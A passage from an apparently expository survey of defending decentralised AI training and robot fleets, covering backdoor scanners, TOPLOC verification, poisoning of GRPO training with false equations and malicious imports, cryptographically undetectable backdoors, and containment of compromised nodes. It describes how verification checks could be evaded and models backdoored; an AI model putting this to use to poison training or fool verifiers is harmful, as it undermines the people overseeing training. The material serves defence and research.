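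A malware scan looks for harmful code, so it will not find a backdoor in a model's weights. Microsoft built a scanner for backdoors in language models. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor, so the scanner gets the model to reproduce memorised text, then searches that text for phrases that dominate the model's attention and make its output unusually predictable. The scanner does not need to find the exact trigger phrase, because an incomplete one often activates the backdoor too.

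The scanner had a low false-alarm rate on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and it can miss other backdoors. Microsoft tested it only on language models, so the results are weak evidence of how well it would work on a network that controls a robot.

### Repeating a sample of the work

Validators can check a node's work by repeating it. *SENTINEL* (2026) points out that with 320 workers, checking everything this way would leave 160 to do the work and 160 to repeat it. Random spot checks take much less compute.

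If a node cheats on a share $p$ of its batches, and validators check a random share $q$, each batch has a chance $pq$ of being both false and checked. The chance of catching the node within $k$ batches is

$$1-(1-pq)^k .$$

With $p=0.2$, $q=0.05$ and $k=200$, this is $1-0.99^{200}$, or about 87%.

A node that cheats less often is caught later, but it doesn't submit more bad batches on average before then. Each bad batch has a 5% chance of being checked, so the node submits an average of $1/q = 20$ bad batches, including the first one validators catch. An attacker who needs only five bad batches has a 77% chance of submitting them all unchecked.

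The formula assumes that the node can't predict the checks, that a check never misses a bad batch, and that honest work never fails. If honest nodes failed 1% of checks by accident, about one in ten would fail at least once in 200 batches. *SENTINEL* uses a violation counter with a forgiveness mechanism so that a temporary anomaly doesn't get an honest worker banned.

Honest work can fail an exact comparison because the order in which a graphics card adds numbers affects how it rounds them. In a language model, a tiny rounding difference can change one token (a word or part of a word), which may then change the rest of the answer. *Gumbel Substitution* (Fanucci and El Hassani, 2026) reports that only 67 of 128 rollouts were identical when regenerated on the same card. Validators therefore need a test that tolerates rounding differences but still detects cheating.

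### TOPLOC and the checks in INTELLECT-2

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares the model's internal activations. After every 32 tokens, the worker takes the 128 largest activations in the final layer, which rounding affects least, and encodes them as the coefficients of a polynomial. The polynomial takes up 258 bytes, whereas all the final-layer activations for those tokens would take up 262 kilobytes in an eight-billion-parameter model.

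The validator runs the finished text through the correct model and compares its activations with the worker's. This is much faster than generating the text, because the model can process all the tokens at once. One comparison counts how many of the 128 values differ in their exponent, the part of a stored number that gives its rough size. The limit was 38 mismatches. Honest runs on different hardware and software differed in at most 28 values, while runs with a secretly altered prompt differed in at least 67 and runs with a different model in at least 125. In these tests, TOPLOC produced no false positives or false negatives.

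Cryptographic proofs could give a stronger guarantee, but they are much slower. Ong and colleagues estimate that an earlier system, zkLLM, would need about 23 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model. TOPLOC adds about a quarter of a millisecond per token. *TensorCommitments* (2026) estimates that cryptographic proofs still take minutes per query.

INTELLECT-2 used TOPLOC in a real training run. Producing the proofs slowed the workers by about 1%, and validators checked random subsets of the submissions, usually within a minute. If a submission failed the check, the system penalised the worker and removed it from the pool.

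TOPLOC shows that the correct model processed a text, but not that the model wrote it. A worker could have a smaller model write the answer, then run that answer through the correct model to produce valid activations. INTELLECT-2 therefore also checked how likely each token was under the correct model. If a smaller model wrote the text, the token probabilities form a second cluster near zero. To stop workers from cutting answers short, the validators required each answer to reach the maximum length or to end at a point where the model's probability of stopping was above 0.1.

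The workers couldn't choose easy questions either, because a formula assigned questions based on the worker's address, the training step and how many submissions the worker had already made. Validators could repeat the calculation. Another check rejected rewards outside the permitted range, but detecting a false reward within that range, such as a 1 for a wrong answer, requires grading the answer again.

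Small changes to the model are harder to detect, as Ong and colleagues acknowledge for slight fine-tuning and minor changes to the prompt. This matters in reinforcement learning because successive checkpoints are very similar, and a worker that used a slightly altered one might pass the check.

### Correct answers that carry poison

A node can also attack the training with answers that earn full reward. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, studied this in decentralised GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), where nodes train language models on one another's completions. For each question, the models produce a group of completions, and a program scores them, usually by checking the format and the final answer. Completion $i$ with reward $r_i$ gets the advantage

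$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes completions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

Every token in a completion gets the same advantage, which an attacker can exploit. If one of four completions is correct, its advantage is 1.73, and training reinforces all of its tokens, including any that an attacker added.

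Blagoev and colleagues compare two arrangements. In the vertical one, each node chooses its own questions and writes all the completions for them. In the horizontal one, every node answers the same questions and contributes some of the completions for each. (These terms have a different meaning in federated learning, as described earlier.) An attacker in the vertical arrangement controls whole groups of completions, so it can succeed with a smaller share of the nodes.

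In the main experiments, one of four nodes was malicious and the models had 1.5 billion parameters. The attacker added an irrelevant phrase to correct solutions, inserted the false equation 2 + 2 = 5, or made programs import a library that the attacker might control. The phrase appeared in almost all the honest models' completions within 40 training iterations, and the false equation levelled off at about 90%. The library attack succeeded in just over half of cases. A fourth attack, a form of denial of service, taught the models to pad their answers to more than twice the original length.

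In the first defence, each node runs an incoming completion through its own model and rejects it if any token is not among the 50 most likely at that point. This works only when all nodes have the same model. It stopped the phrase and the library but missed most of the false equations, because "5" is often among the 50 most likely tokens after "2 + 2 =". Gensyn's *Hail to the Thief*, a summary from the company behind the study, reports that the check caught about 20% of them. If spot checks caught only 20% of the bad batches they examined, the 87% in the earlier example would fall to 33%.

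The second defence asks another language model to judge each completion. The table shows the share of completions that different judges accepted.

| Judge | False equation | Added phrase | Honest solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, with reasoning | 1.54% | 3.75% | 74.75% |
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 19.44% | 86% | 95% |
| 32 billion parameters, with reasoning | 1.23% | 37% | 96% |

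Training used the first judge, which blocked the most poison overall but also rejected a quarter of the honest solutions. If a quarter of all completions were malicious, about 44% of its rejections would be of honest solutions. That may be tolerable for filtering training data, but a single rejection is weak grounds for removing a node. The largest judge often ignored the added phrase, apparently because it focused on the mathematics.

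With the 14-billion-parameter judge in place, the false equation still spread until about iteration 50, and then the honest models unlearned it. Blagoev and colleagues report that the judge completely stopped the library attack on code, but Gensyn says that the judge was not used successfully on code. None of the attackers tried to deceive the judge.

Neither defence stopped the denial-of-service attack. The attacker asked the trained model each question 80 times and submitted the longest of the answers that earned the highest reward. That answer was correct and contained only tokens the model was likely to produce. A limit on length would help, but the right limit depends on the task.

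### Fixing the random numbers in advance

The denial-of-service attacker could keep generating new answers because it controlled the random numbers that the model uses to choose tokens. If the system fixes those numbers beforehand, a validator can predict almost every token. *DiFR* (2025) uses this idea to check companies that run models for others. It detects a model compressed to four-bit numbers with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens.

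Fanucci and El Hassani apply the same check to reinforcement learning. For each token position, a coordinator fixes a random number $G_v$ for every possible token $v$. The worker must then choose

$$y = \arg\max_v\,(\ell_v + G_v),$$

where $\ell_v$ is the model's score for token $v$. The numbers come from a Gumbel distribution, which makes this choice equivalent to ordinary random sampling. The trainer repeats the calculation with the same numbers and counts how often the tokens match, ignoring positions where one token was almost certain.

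In laboratory tests, honest workers at normal precision matched on 98.6% to 99.4% of these tokens, and a four-bit model matched on about 85.5%. The system rejects a rollout that matches on less than 90%, or one that contains a token scoring far below the trainer's choice. The trainer already has to run every rollout it trains on through its model, so checking them all takes almost no extra computation. It does not train on groups of rollouts whose rewards are too similar for the model to learn much from, and it checks a random 15% of those.

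Fanucci and El Hassani used the method to train a nine-billion-parameter model for 158 steps in October and November 2026, with rollouts from 161 accounts. Early in the run, the checks stopped a worker whose match rate fell as low as 58%. The worker was either broken or forging its output.

Where the tokens differ, the trainer uses its own token as the training target and keeps the worker's only as context. A false "5" after "2 + 2 =" would usually become a "4" in the training target. A worker also can't draw 80 answers and pick the longest, although it can withhold a whole group and lose the payment. The design should weaken both attacks that the token-probability check missed, but a skilled attacker could adapt. Fanucci and El Hassani give no general guarantee of catching a forger who stays within the limits. A worker might also use its knowledge of the later random numbers to steer the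 text towards a result it wants.

A robot's work is harder to check because part of it happens in the physical world. In a simulator, a validator can repeat a recorded action from the same state and see whether it produces the same reward and next state. In the warehouse, it can recompute the action robot 7's policy should have chosen from the recorded observation, but it can't recreate what was in front of the camera. An attacker who alters the camera data before it reaches the robot's computer, much as Lin and colleagues altered observations, would therefore escape every check described here.

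## Why debugging may not find the cause

When a check flags robot 7, the operators know that something is wrong but not what. A bug in the driving software, a worn chip and an intruder could all produce the same odd turn. Engineers usually find the cause by repeating the failure and changing one thing at a time until it disappears. Both steps are difficult in practice with a team of learning robots, and for some diagnostic questions researchers have proved that no method can always succeed.

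### Finding the agent behind a bad result

A team may perform badly even when none of its nodes is compromised. In *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026) tested teams with no attacker in four simulated environments. With random starting positions, the teams' rewards fell more than two standard deviations below their own average in up to 5.6% of episodes. An operator who saw only one of those episodes might suspect an attack.

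To find such failures faster, Gross and colleagues compare what the agents expect. Agents that share a reward should predict similar totals from the same situation. For each starting state $s$, the method adds up the disagreements between all pairs of agents,

$$D(s) = \sum_{i<j} \left| \max_a Q_i(o_i,a) - \max_a Q_j(o_j,a) \right| ,$$

where $o_i$ is what agent $i$ observes and $Q_i$ its value estimate. It then runs only the states where $D(s)$ is unusually high. In one task, an agent that can't move has to tell another where to go. Combined with a search for bad starting positions, the method found 1,008 failures there in 4,444 episodes. Random testing found 1,250 in 25,000. (A failure in this comparison was a reward as low as the worst 5% of random episodes.)

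The method also misses many failures. In a game where a knight and a wizard hold off zombies, 63% to 85% of failures had no large disagreement at any step. In a landmark task, the share was 18% for agents trained separately and 74% for agents that shared a network. A disagreement also doesn't show which agent is wrong. Gross and colleagues note that low reward alone cannot distinguish a clash between agents from one agent acting badly. Such testing is more useful for clearing a suspected agent. If a clean copy of the team also fails from the same start, an attacker isn't needed to explain the failure.

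Finding the cause becomes harder when the agents keep learning. Suppose robots 7 and 8 both keep right in a narrow aisle and together make ten deliveries an hour. An attacker makes robot 7 keep left, and robot 8 soon learns to do the same. Keeping left is slower, so the pair now makes eight. An engineer tries restoring the old policies one robot at a time.

| Deliveries per hour | Robot 8: old policy | Robot 8: adapted policy |
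|---|---|---|
| Robot 7: old policy | 10 | 3 |
| Robot 7: compromised policy | 3 | 8 |

Restoring only robot 7 cuts the total from eight deliveries to three, so its healthy policy looks like the faulty one. Only restoring both robots helps. The Shapley value, a standard formula for dividing a team's result among its members, averages each robot's effect over every order in which the engineer could restore them. Here it is one extra delivery for each robot, although the attacker tampered with only robot 7. For twenty robots, the full calculation would need about a million combinations of old and new policies.

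### Runs that do not repeat

The engineers want to replay rounds 340 to 520 and watch the fault appear. An exact replay needs the same inputs, the same random numbers and the same order of operations. The order matters because computers round after each addition. If each result is rounded to three significant digits, $(1000-1000)+0.4$ is 0.4, but $1000+(-1000+0.4)$ is 0, because −999.6 rounds to −1000.

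Reinforcement learning can amplify these tiny differences, because each policy collects the data it learns from next. In *Beyond Model Capacity* (2026), agents learned to choose investments using PPO, a widely used policy gradient method. Repeated runs with the same settings, device and seed (the number that fixes the random draws) scored between −5.1% and +33.5% on the validation measure, which covers 72% of the range across 100 different seeds. However, investment returns exaggerate the differences between policies. Two runs starting from the same weights shared nearly 14 of their 15 holdings but earned very different returns.

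Timing adds more variation. *On the Design Space of Discrete Diffusion Online Adaptation for Molecular Optimization* (2026) reports that records reach the buffer in an order that depends on how long each call takes. A run with a time limit also completes fewer rounds of training on a busy machine. Twenty robots that exchange parameters over a wireless network would have the same problem.

Better engineering can remove much of this variation between runs. *GzDRL* (2026) describes a robot simulator with deterministic state transitions, in which five PPO runs with the same seed produced matching learning curves. Zheng, Wang and colleagues at the technology company ByteDance enforced a fixed order of computation and communication while training language models (*SDCs in the Wild*, 2026). This changed the time per step by less than 0.01% and cut debugging time by 70%. A replay also has to use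 the original number of graphics processors (GPUs). In the same study, halving the number from 128 to 64 changed the training loss more than a faulty GPU did.

In the warehouse, a recording helps only until the replayed policy picks a different action, because the recording doesn't show what would have happened after that action.

When investigators cannot replay a suspect run exactly, they have to compare it with many other runs. Suppose they rerun the period 19 times from a clean checkpoint, and the original result falls outside the range of all 19. Ordinary variation alone would produce that in 2 cases out of 20, or 10%. Reducing that chance to 1% takes 199 reruns.

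### Faulty chips and ordinary bugs

Silent data corruption occurs when hardware returns a wrong result without reporting an error. Zheng and colleagues examined 23 GPUs with this fault. Thirteen were first noticed because they disrupted live training. The errors often looked like software bugs, so engineers could spend weeks searching correct code. In one case, they started ten runs from the same checkpoint. The loss jumped in runs 1 and 2, stayed normal in runs 3 and 4, then jumped in runs 5, 6, 8 and 9, at different steps than in the first two runs.

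Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the faulty GPUs. Many faults appeared only with particular operations and numbers, so a GPU could pass a general test and still fail on the real job. To an investigator, this looks like a backdoor that activates only on its trigger. Recording more data can also hide the fault. When the engineers recorded more intermediate results, the error rate of two GPUs fell, apparently because the recording changed the timing.

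*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng et al., 2026) reports 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs during 35 million GPU-hours of continuous training monitoring. Only three of the incidents caused a visible training failure. One faulty GPU passed every offline test after a reboot, but the fault returned a month later. The monitor also raised an alarm over a bug that made the training software write data outside its own area of memory.

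At one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, 10,000 GPUs would have one roughly every eight days, while twenty robots with one GPU each would have one roughly every eleven years. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) cites a similar order of frequency at Meta, with six interruptions from silent data corruption during 54 days of a large training run. An unexplained wrong number in a large cluster may well come from a chip fault. In the warehouse, that explanation is much less likely at the outset, although a robot's computer may fail more often than one in a data centre, and the monitor will have missed some faults.

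### Inspecting a machine with its own tools

If the cause is malware, the tools on the machine may be compromised too. The classic example is the compromised compiler that Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler turns source code into a program the machine can run.

Thompson's attacker changes the compiler in two ways. When it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password. When it compiles a new version of the compiler, it adds both changes to that version. The attacker then restores the compiler's original source code. Anyone who suspects the compiler can read every line of the source, find nothing wrong, recompile it, and get the compromised compiler back.

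Rebuilding robot 7's software from clean source code therefore doesn't help if the build runs on a machine that the intruder has reached.

David Wheeler later developed diverse double-compiling, a test for Thompson's attack. An engineer compiles the suspect compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler matches its source and the builds are reproducible, the final output should be identical to the suspect compiler's binary, bit for bit. The test works as long as the second compiler doesn't contain the same malicious code, but it cannot detect malicious code that is still in the source. Like attestation by a security chip, it relies on something the intruder does not control, in this case the second compiler.

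### What Cohen's proof rules out

Even an outside machine with sound tools can't recognise every malicious program. Fred Cohen proved this for viruses in *Computer Viruses: Theory and Experiments* (1984), which defines a virus as a program that can infect other programs by inserting a possibly altered copy of itself.

Suppose a detector $D$ can correctly determine whether any program is a virus. An attacker can then write a program $P$ that first runs $D$ on $P$ itself. If $D$ returns "virus", $P$ stops and infects nothing, so it is not a virus. If $D$ returns "not a virus", $P$ spreads, so it is a virus. $D$ is wrong in both cases, so no such detector exists.

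The proof rules out a detector that correctly answers yes or no for every possible program. A detector can still be right about every program found in a particular warehouse, and it can recognise known viruses. It can also avoid either missed viruses or false alarms by accepting more of the other. For example, allowing robots to run only approved software blocks every unapproved virus, but also many harmless programs. This is reasonable for a robot whose software rarely changes. The contradiction in the proof also doesn't arise if the detector may answer "don't know".

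Cohen's argument also doesn't apply to an ordinary policy network with fixed parameters. Such a network performs a fixed series of calculations and always finishes, so a tester could in principle try every possible input. The obstacle is the amount of computing this would take, because there are far too many inputs. Even a black-and-white image of 300 pixels has more possible versions than there are atoms in the observable universe.

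### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Cryptographers can show that some searches are infeasible if certain problems are hard to solve. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, uses this kind of argument to hide backdoors in classifiers, models that sort inputs into classes. The attacker is whoever trains the model.

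One backdoor construction uses digital signatures. The attacker adds a check to the model so that it outputs the attacker's chosen answer when the input contains a valid hidden signature. Only the holder of the private key can produce such inputs, so testers who can query the model but not read its parameters would have to forge a signature to trigger the backdoor. Someone who can read the parameters might still notice the added check.

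The other construction applies to learning algorithms that start by drawing random numbers and making them part of the model. The attacker draws these numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern, then trains the model normally. Even if the defender can see the finished model, the training data and the random numbers, no efficient algorithm can tell them from clean ones. The proof assumes that a problem related to those behind lattice-based encryption is hard. It covers particular learning algorithms and has not been extended to policies trained by reinforcement learning.

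Someone who cannot detect a backdoor may still be able to prevent or remove it. If the defenders supply the random numbers themselves and can verify that the trainer used them, the second construction fails. Goldwasser (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, describes ways to remove some backdoors without finding them. The idea is easiest to follow for a model $f$ whose correct answers form a linear function, because then

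$$f(x) = f(x+r) - f(r)$$

for any $r$. A defender who wants the answer for a suspicious input $x$ picks $r$ at random, asks the model about $x+r$ and about $r$, and subtracts. Neither question is likely to contain the trigger. The guarantees need the correct answers to follow a mathematical pattern of this kind, and a policy for driving around a warehouse is unlikely to do so.

Another reply concerns attackers who can only poison the training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers a secret rule that decides which inputs are triggers and that reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. If the model learns to follow the rule from those examples, a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training procedure and get an equally accurate copy of the rule. An attacker can't plant a rule this way if it is too hard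 to learn. In tests on four language models, both the attacker and the defender succeeded when the secret was easy to learn, and both did no better than chance when it was hard.

To use Kaneko's result, the defender must already have examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, perhaps from an earlier incident. The result concerns recovering the trigger rule and gives no test for whether a model has a backdoor. Whether it applies also depends on which machine the intruder controls. It covers a worker that can only submit false labels, if the worker's examples meet the conditions of the proof, but an intruder on the trainer can write the parameters directly.

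### When the records look the same

Even complete records of the team's plans and rewards may not show how dangerous a compromised agent is. In Sun and Wang's model, a central controller announces a planned action for every agent. A fixed group of compromised agents sees the plan and may replace its own actions before they take effect. The controller observes the reward and the next state, but not the replacement actions.

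Let $W(\pi)$ be the average reward that policy $\pi$ would earn against the most harmful replacements, and $v^\star$ the highest value of $W$ that any policy can reach. In episode $k$, the controller uses policy $\pi_k$ and expects to earn $m_k$ under the attack that takes place. Over $K$ episodes,

$$\underbrace{\sum_k \big(v^\star - W(\pi_k)\big)}_{\text{security regret}} = \underbrace{\sum_k \big(v^\star - m_k\big)}_{\text{return regret}} + \underbrace{\sum_k \big(m_k - W(\pi_k)\big)}_{\text{response gap}} .$$

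Security regret measures how exposed the policies were to the worst attack, and return regret measures how much harm the actual attack did. The response gap is the difference between the two, which is the harm the attackers could have done but didn't.

A simple example with two aisles proves that this gap can stay hidden. Suppose robot 1, which is healthy, makes each delivery through aisle A or aisle B. Robot 7 is known to be compromised. It can block only one of the aisles, and nobody knows which. For now it blocks neither, so every delivery succeeds and earns a reward of 1. The records are therefore the same whichever aisle robot 7 can block, and the return regret is zero.

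If robot 1 chooses aisle A with probability $p$, its success rate against the worst attack is $p$ if A is safe and $1-p$ if B is safe. The best possible rate is 1, so the shortfalls are $1-p$ and $p$, which always add up to 1. After 100 deliveries they add up to 100, so in at least one of the two cases the expected security regret is 50 or more. No learning algorithm can avoid this growth, because it receives the same data in both cases.

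The theorem limits what the team can know about its safety, but it doesn't cover how hard it is to identify the culprit. Filming robot 7 wouldn't help either, because it hasn't yet done anything harmful. Engineers would learn which aisle is safe by making a robot attempt the blocking manoeuvre once, in a simulator or an empty hall. Zhou and Liu (2023), in *Robustness Testing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, automate a related search. Their method looks for the agents and actions that would lower the team's estimated value most, then alters those agents' observations to provoke the actions.

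Sun and Wang also give a learning algorithm that doesn't identify the compromised agents, because it only needs to choose plans that hold up under attack. Each state and planned action has a set of possible outcomes, one for every way the compromised agents might respond, and the algorithm learns which plans still lead to good results. If robot 7 keeps spoiling deliveries through aisle A, the controller can learn from the rewards alone to use aisle B, whether or not it has identified robot 7 as the cause.

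Over $K$ episodes, the expected return regret grows no faster than $H^2 S\sqrt{AK}$, up to constants and logarithms, where $H$ is the number of steps per episode, $S$ the number of states and $A$ the number of joint actions. The average loss per episode therefore shrinks towards zero as $K$ grows. If the attackers always do as much damage as they can, the response gap is zero and the same bound applies to the security regret, so attackers can leave the team falsely confident only if they hold back.

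This result is so far about what is possible in principle. With the constants that Sun and Wang give, even the smallest case (two agents with two actions each, one state and one step) needs about five million episodes before the guarantee is better than assuming total failure. Twenty robots with five actions each have 95 trillion joint actions. The algorithm also relies on an optimisation step that nobody has shown how to do efficiently.

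If robot 7 has to act before it sees the plan, robot 1 can protect itself by choosing at random. Suppose there are two aisles, and a delivery fails whenever both robots enter the same one. If robot 1 picks its aisle at random, the delivery succeeds half the time whatever robot 7 does, but robot 7 can learn to match any fixed choice. Choosing at random gives no protection if robot 7 sees each choice before it acts, so the controller should not send every robot the whole plan.

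### Acting without a diagnosis

Investigators should secure the evidence before anyone attempts a repair. Rebooting robot 7 would erase malware that runs only in memory, along with the list of its open connections, and could hide a hardware fault for weeks, as it did for Lei and colleagues. Investigators should copy the memory before they restart the machine or work on its disk, and store the copies and their hashes elsewhere. In a learning system, they also need to save the checkpoints, the random seeds, the software versions, and the incoming messages in their order of arrival, because nobody can replay the suspect rounds without them.

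The replay needs a trusted machine for comparison. Zheng and colleagues run two copies of the same training job from the same checkpoint and compare hashes only where one group of machines passes results to the next. This slows training by about 3%, whereas checking the output of every operation on all machines would have added 684% to the running time. Once they know which group differs, they record every intermediate result in that group and in a healthy one, and look for the first mismatch. The training job resumes within an hour without the suspect machines, while the search for the faulty GPU continues offline. The system has handled 40 incidents this way.

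The same comparison would work for robot 7's updates. Engineers could load its parameters from round 339 onto a clean computer, feed in the recorded observations and messages, and look for the first update that differs from robot 7's. A mismatch would show when the fault occurred, but not whether malware or a bad chip caused it. Running a copy of robot 7's disk on sound, disconnected hardware can help distinguish the two. If the errors recur there, the software is the likely cause. If all the updates match, robot 7 probably computed correctly, and the more likely cause is something both runs shared, such as a poisoned starting checkpoint, false messages from a neighbour or a bug in the approved code.

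The comparison may also be inconclusive, and no scan can prove that robot 7 is clean. In that case, replacing its computer and installing software built elsewhere is safer than deleting only the malware the search found, and it works for a bad chip too. But a new computer doesn't clean poisoned parameters or cancel a stolen password, so somebody has to keep examining the old one after the robot is back at work.

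## Isolating a suspected node

Operators can limit the harm from robot 7 before they know what is wrong with it. Their options range from giving its updates less weight to taking it off the floor, and each blocks some of the ways a compromised node can harm the others. Many alarms are false, so it makes sense to start with measures that are easy to undo.

| Measure | Harm it stops | Harm that continues |
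|---|---|---|
| Lower the node's weight | Part of its pull on the shared parameters | The rest of that pull, false messages, bad driving, malware |
| Reject its updates and records | New poison in parameters and replay buffers | False messages, bad driving, malware |
| Cut its messages to other agents | False inputs to their policies | Bad driving, malware |
| Revoke its credentials | New logins under its name, from any computer | Programs already running, bad driving |
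| Block its network traffic | Remote control, malware spreading from the node | Bad driving, stolen passwords used elsewhere |
| Stop or contain the machine | Harmful movements | The obstacle it leaves behind, stolen passwords used elsewhere |

A stronger measure doesn't always include the weaker ones. A robot that has stopped driving may still be sending updates, and an intruder who has copied its key can send them from another computer. None of these measures removes the poisoned parameters that other robots have already absorbed, so removing them requires a rollback.

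### Less weight, or none

In the three-node example, the two honest nodes gave the stubborn node a weight of one third. If they give it a weight $c$ instead, then after $k$ rounds of averaging they hold

$$x_k = 1-(1-c)^k .$$

The honest nodes get halfway to the stubborn node's value in round 2 when $c=1/3$ and in round 21 when $c=1/30$. Cutting the weight to a tenth makes the drift take about ten times as long, but the honest nodes still end up at the stubborn node's value.

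The honest nodes' own learning improves the outcome. If they again move a fraction $\alpha$ back towards 0 before every round, they settle at $c/(c+\alpha-c\alpha)$. The lower weight reduces this value from 0.83 to 0.26 with $\alpha=0.1$, but only from 0.98 to 0.78 with $\alpha=0.01$. A lower weight is therefore useful while somebody checks whether an alarm is false, but its protection is weakest late in training, when the learning steps are small.

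Giving robot 7's parameters a weight of zero blocks this route only if every neighbour does it. If robot 6 keeps accepting robot 7's parameters and the others average with robot 6, plain averaging still draws all of them towards robot 7's values. The fleet needs an announcement that robot 7 cannot forge or suppress, such as a signed list of isolated robots that the operators send directly to each robot.

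Rejecting nodes also leaves the network with fewer connections. In the ring described earlier, each robot exchanges parameters with the two nearest robots on each side. The ring stays connected if it loses two adjacent robots, but losing another adjacent pair on the opposite side splits it into two groups that no longer learn from each other.

By the time an alarm is raised, it is usually too late to contain poisoned parameters by rejecting robots. In the warehouse example, the farthest robot in the ring is ten places from robot 7, and parameters travel two places per round, so robot 7's influence reaches the whole fleet in five rounds. The alarm comes 180 rounds after the infection. Rejecting every robot that had averaged with robot 7, directly or indirectly, would then mean rejecting all twenty.

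### Cutting messages that the team relies on

A trained policy may depend on the messages that operators cut off when they isolate a node. Suppose a traffic light averages the queue lengths its four neighbours report, which are 8, 6, 4 and 2, and gets 5. If the operators cut off the neighbour that reported 8, the light averages the other three reports and gets 4. If its software replaces the missing report with a zero, it gets 3. Either way, it underestimates the traffic even though every report it received was true.

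Murimi tried this measure after running the traffic-light detector. The program took every light on the detector's list and set the links to and from its neighbours to zero in the communication policy, without retraining. This helped in some conditions but didn't meet the preset success criteria across all conditions. In one condition with random sensor noise, cutting the links did statistically significant harm.

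Two causes seem likely. First, the detector performed close to chance against random noise, so many of the lights it cut off were probably healthy. Second, a compromised light that no longer sends messages still controls its own intersection. The traffic it holds up still reaches the neighbouring lights, but they no longer get any reports from that direction.

Removing an agent completely can hurt the team for the same reason, because its teammates learned their policies with it present. If robot 7 always served the cold store, the other nineteen may never have learned to go there. In the StarCraft battles of Lin and colleagues, even instant and perfect isolation would have left four fighters against five. If the team is still training with QMIX, the operators also have to supply a placeholder for the missing agent or rebuild the mixing network, because it has a fixed number of inputs.

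Developers could prepare a team for the loss of a member by removing random teammates during training, much as Li and colleagues prepared theirs for a bad teammate. Training would take longer, and the policies might cooperate a little less well when everyone is present.

### Revoking credentials and blocking traffic

To disable a copied key, the operators have to revoke it at the services that accept it, and those services have to check for revoked keys. If the robots log in with one-hour tokens and the services check only the expiry time, the intruder may keep access for up to an hour. Connections that are already open may last until somebody closes them.

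A key that several robots share is harder to revoke. If all twenty robots sign their messages with one fleet key, revoking it silences all of them until they have a new one. The operators can't protect the new key by encrypting it with the old one, because the intruder has the old one too. They have to encrypt it with a separate key for each robot or have an engineer load it by hand. If each robot has its own signing key, revoking that key affects only that robot.

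Blocking robot 7's network traffic cuts off the intruder's remote control and stops malware from spreading to other machines. Operators should set the block in the network equipment, because malware with administrator rights can remove a block configured on the robot itself. If the robots also communicate directly by radio, each of the other robots must also reject robot 7's traffic.

The incident-response guide from the US standards institute NIST, SP 800-61 Revision 3 (2025), treats containment (keeping the incident from spreading) and eradication (removing what the attacker left behind) as separate outcomes. The previous edition, from 2012, gave more detailed advice on choosing a containment measure, telling responders to consider the possible damage, the need to preserve evidence, the services that must keep running, the effort the measure takes and how long it will last. It also warned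 that disconnecting a machine can cause further damage, because some malware regularly contacts another computer and overwrites or encrypts the disk when it gets no answer.

If robot 7 loses its network connection while following a harmful policy, it will keep driving under that policy, and the operators can no longer tell it to stop. They need a stop channel that the block leaves open, ideally one that acts on the motors without going through the infected computer.

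### What blocking cost a drone network

The CAGE challenges are public competitions in which programs defend a simulated computer network. Scores in the third challenge reflect both the communication lost by isolating a node and the harm from the malware. In *Canaries and Whistles*, Hicks, Mavroudis and colleagues (2023) describe the challenge and the defenders they built for it.

Eighteen drones relay messages for people in a disaster area. All of them have hard-to-remove malware in their firmware. It activates at random, takes full control of a drone and then infects neighbouring drones, floods the network, blocks other drones or intercepts messages. Every drone tries to send one message to another drone at each step, for up to 500 steps. The defenders lose a point for each message that fails or that the malware intercepts, so the worst possible score is −9,000. With no malware, the average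 score is −355 because some drones are out of reach.

A defending program runs on each drone until the malware replaces it. At each step it can do one of the following:

- remove an intruder that has only just reached its own drone, which works 90% of the time;
- retake another drone that the malware fully controls, which works 75% of the time;
- block another drone's traffic, or lift such a block;
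- do nothing.

Retaking a drone uses 10 of the 100 units of bandwidth that each drone along the route has per step, while an ordinary message uses one.

Removing new intruders is not enough. An attempt to infect a neighbour succeeds half the time, and removal then fails one time in ten, so each attempt has a 5% chance of capturing the drone. If an infected drone attacked the same neighbour at every step, it would have a more than 50% chance of capturing it within 14 steps.

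The table shows average scores over 1,000 runs. The last column converts them into the approximate share of messages lost, counting a complete takeover as the loss of all later messages.

| Defenders | Score | Messages lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | −8,292 | 92% |
| Clean their own drone | −7,397 | 82% |
| Clean their own drone, retake suspected neighbours | −8,087 | 90% |
| Clean their own drone, block suspected neighbours | −8,312 | 92% |
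| Learned | −7,618 | 85% |
| Learned, able to broadcast | −6,745 | 75% |
| Best hand-written | −1,578 | 18% |
| 7 hand-written, 11 learned | −1,488 | 17% |

Blocking suspected neighbours made the simple defence worse. Defenders that only cleaned their own drones lost 82% of messages, while those that also blocked neighbours did no better than no defence. They never lifted a block, and a blocked drone can't relay messages for the drone that blocked it. Each block also used a turn they could have spent cleaning, which may explain part of the difference.

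The best hand-written defenders also use blocks, but mostly as part of a repair. Every healthy drone broadcasts its number at each step (the "canary"). If a neighbour stops broadcasting, the others assume it is infected and spread its number through the swarm (the "whistle"). A drone that receives this warning usually blocks the suspected drone, retakes it and then lifts the block. In just over 80% of their turns, the hand-written defenders clean their own drone.

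This detection method works because the simulated malware replaces the program that sends the canary. A real intruder could keep broadcasting the drone's number, or send false whistles about healthy drones. The messages are 16 bits long, too short for a cryptographic signature.

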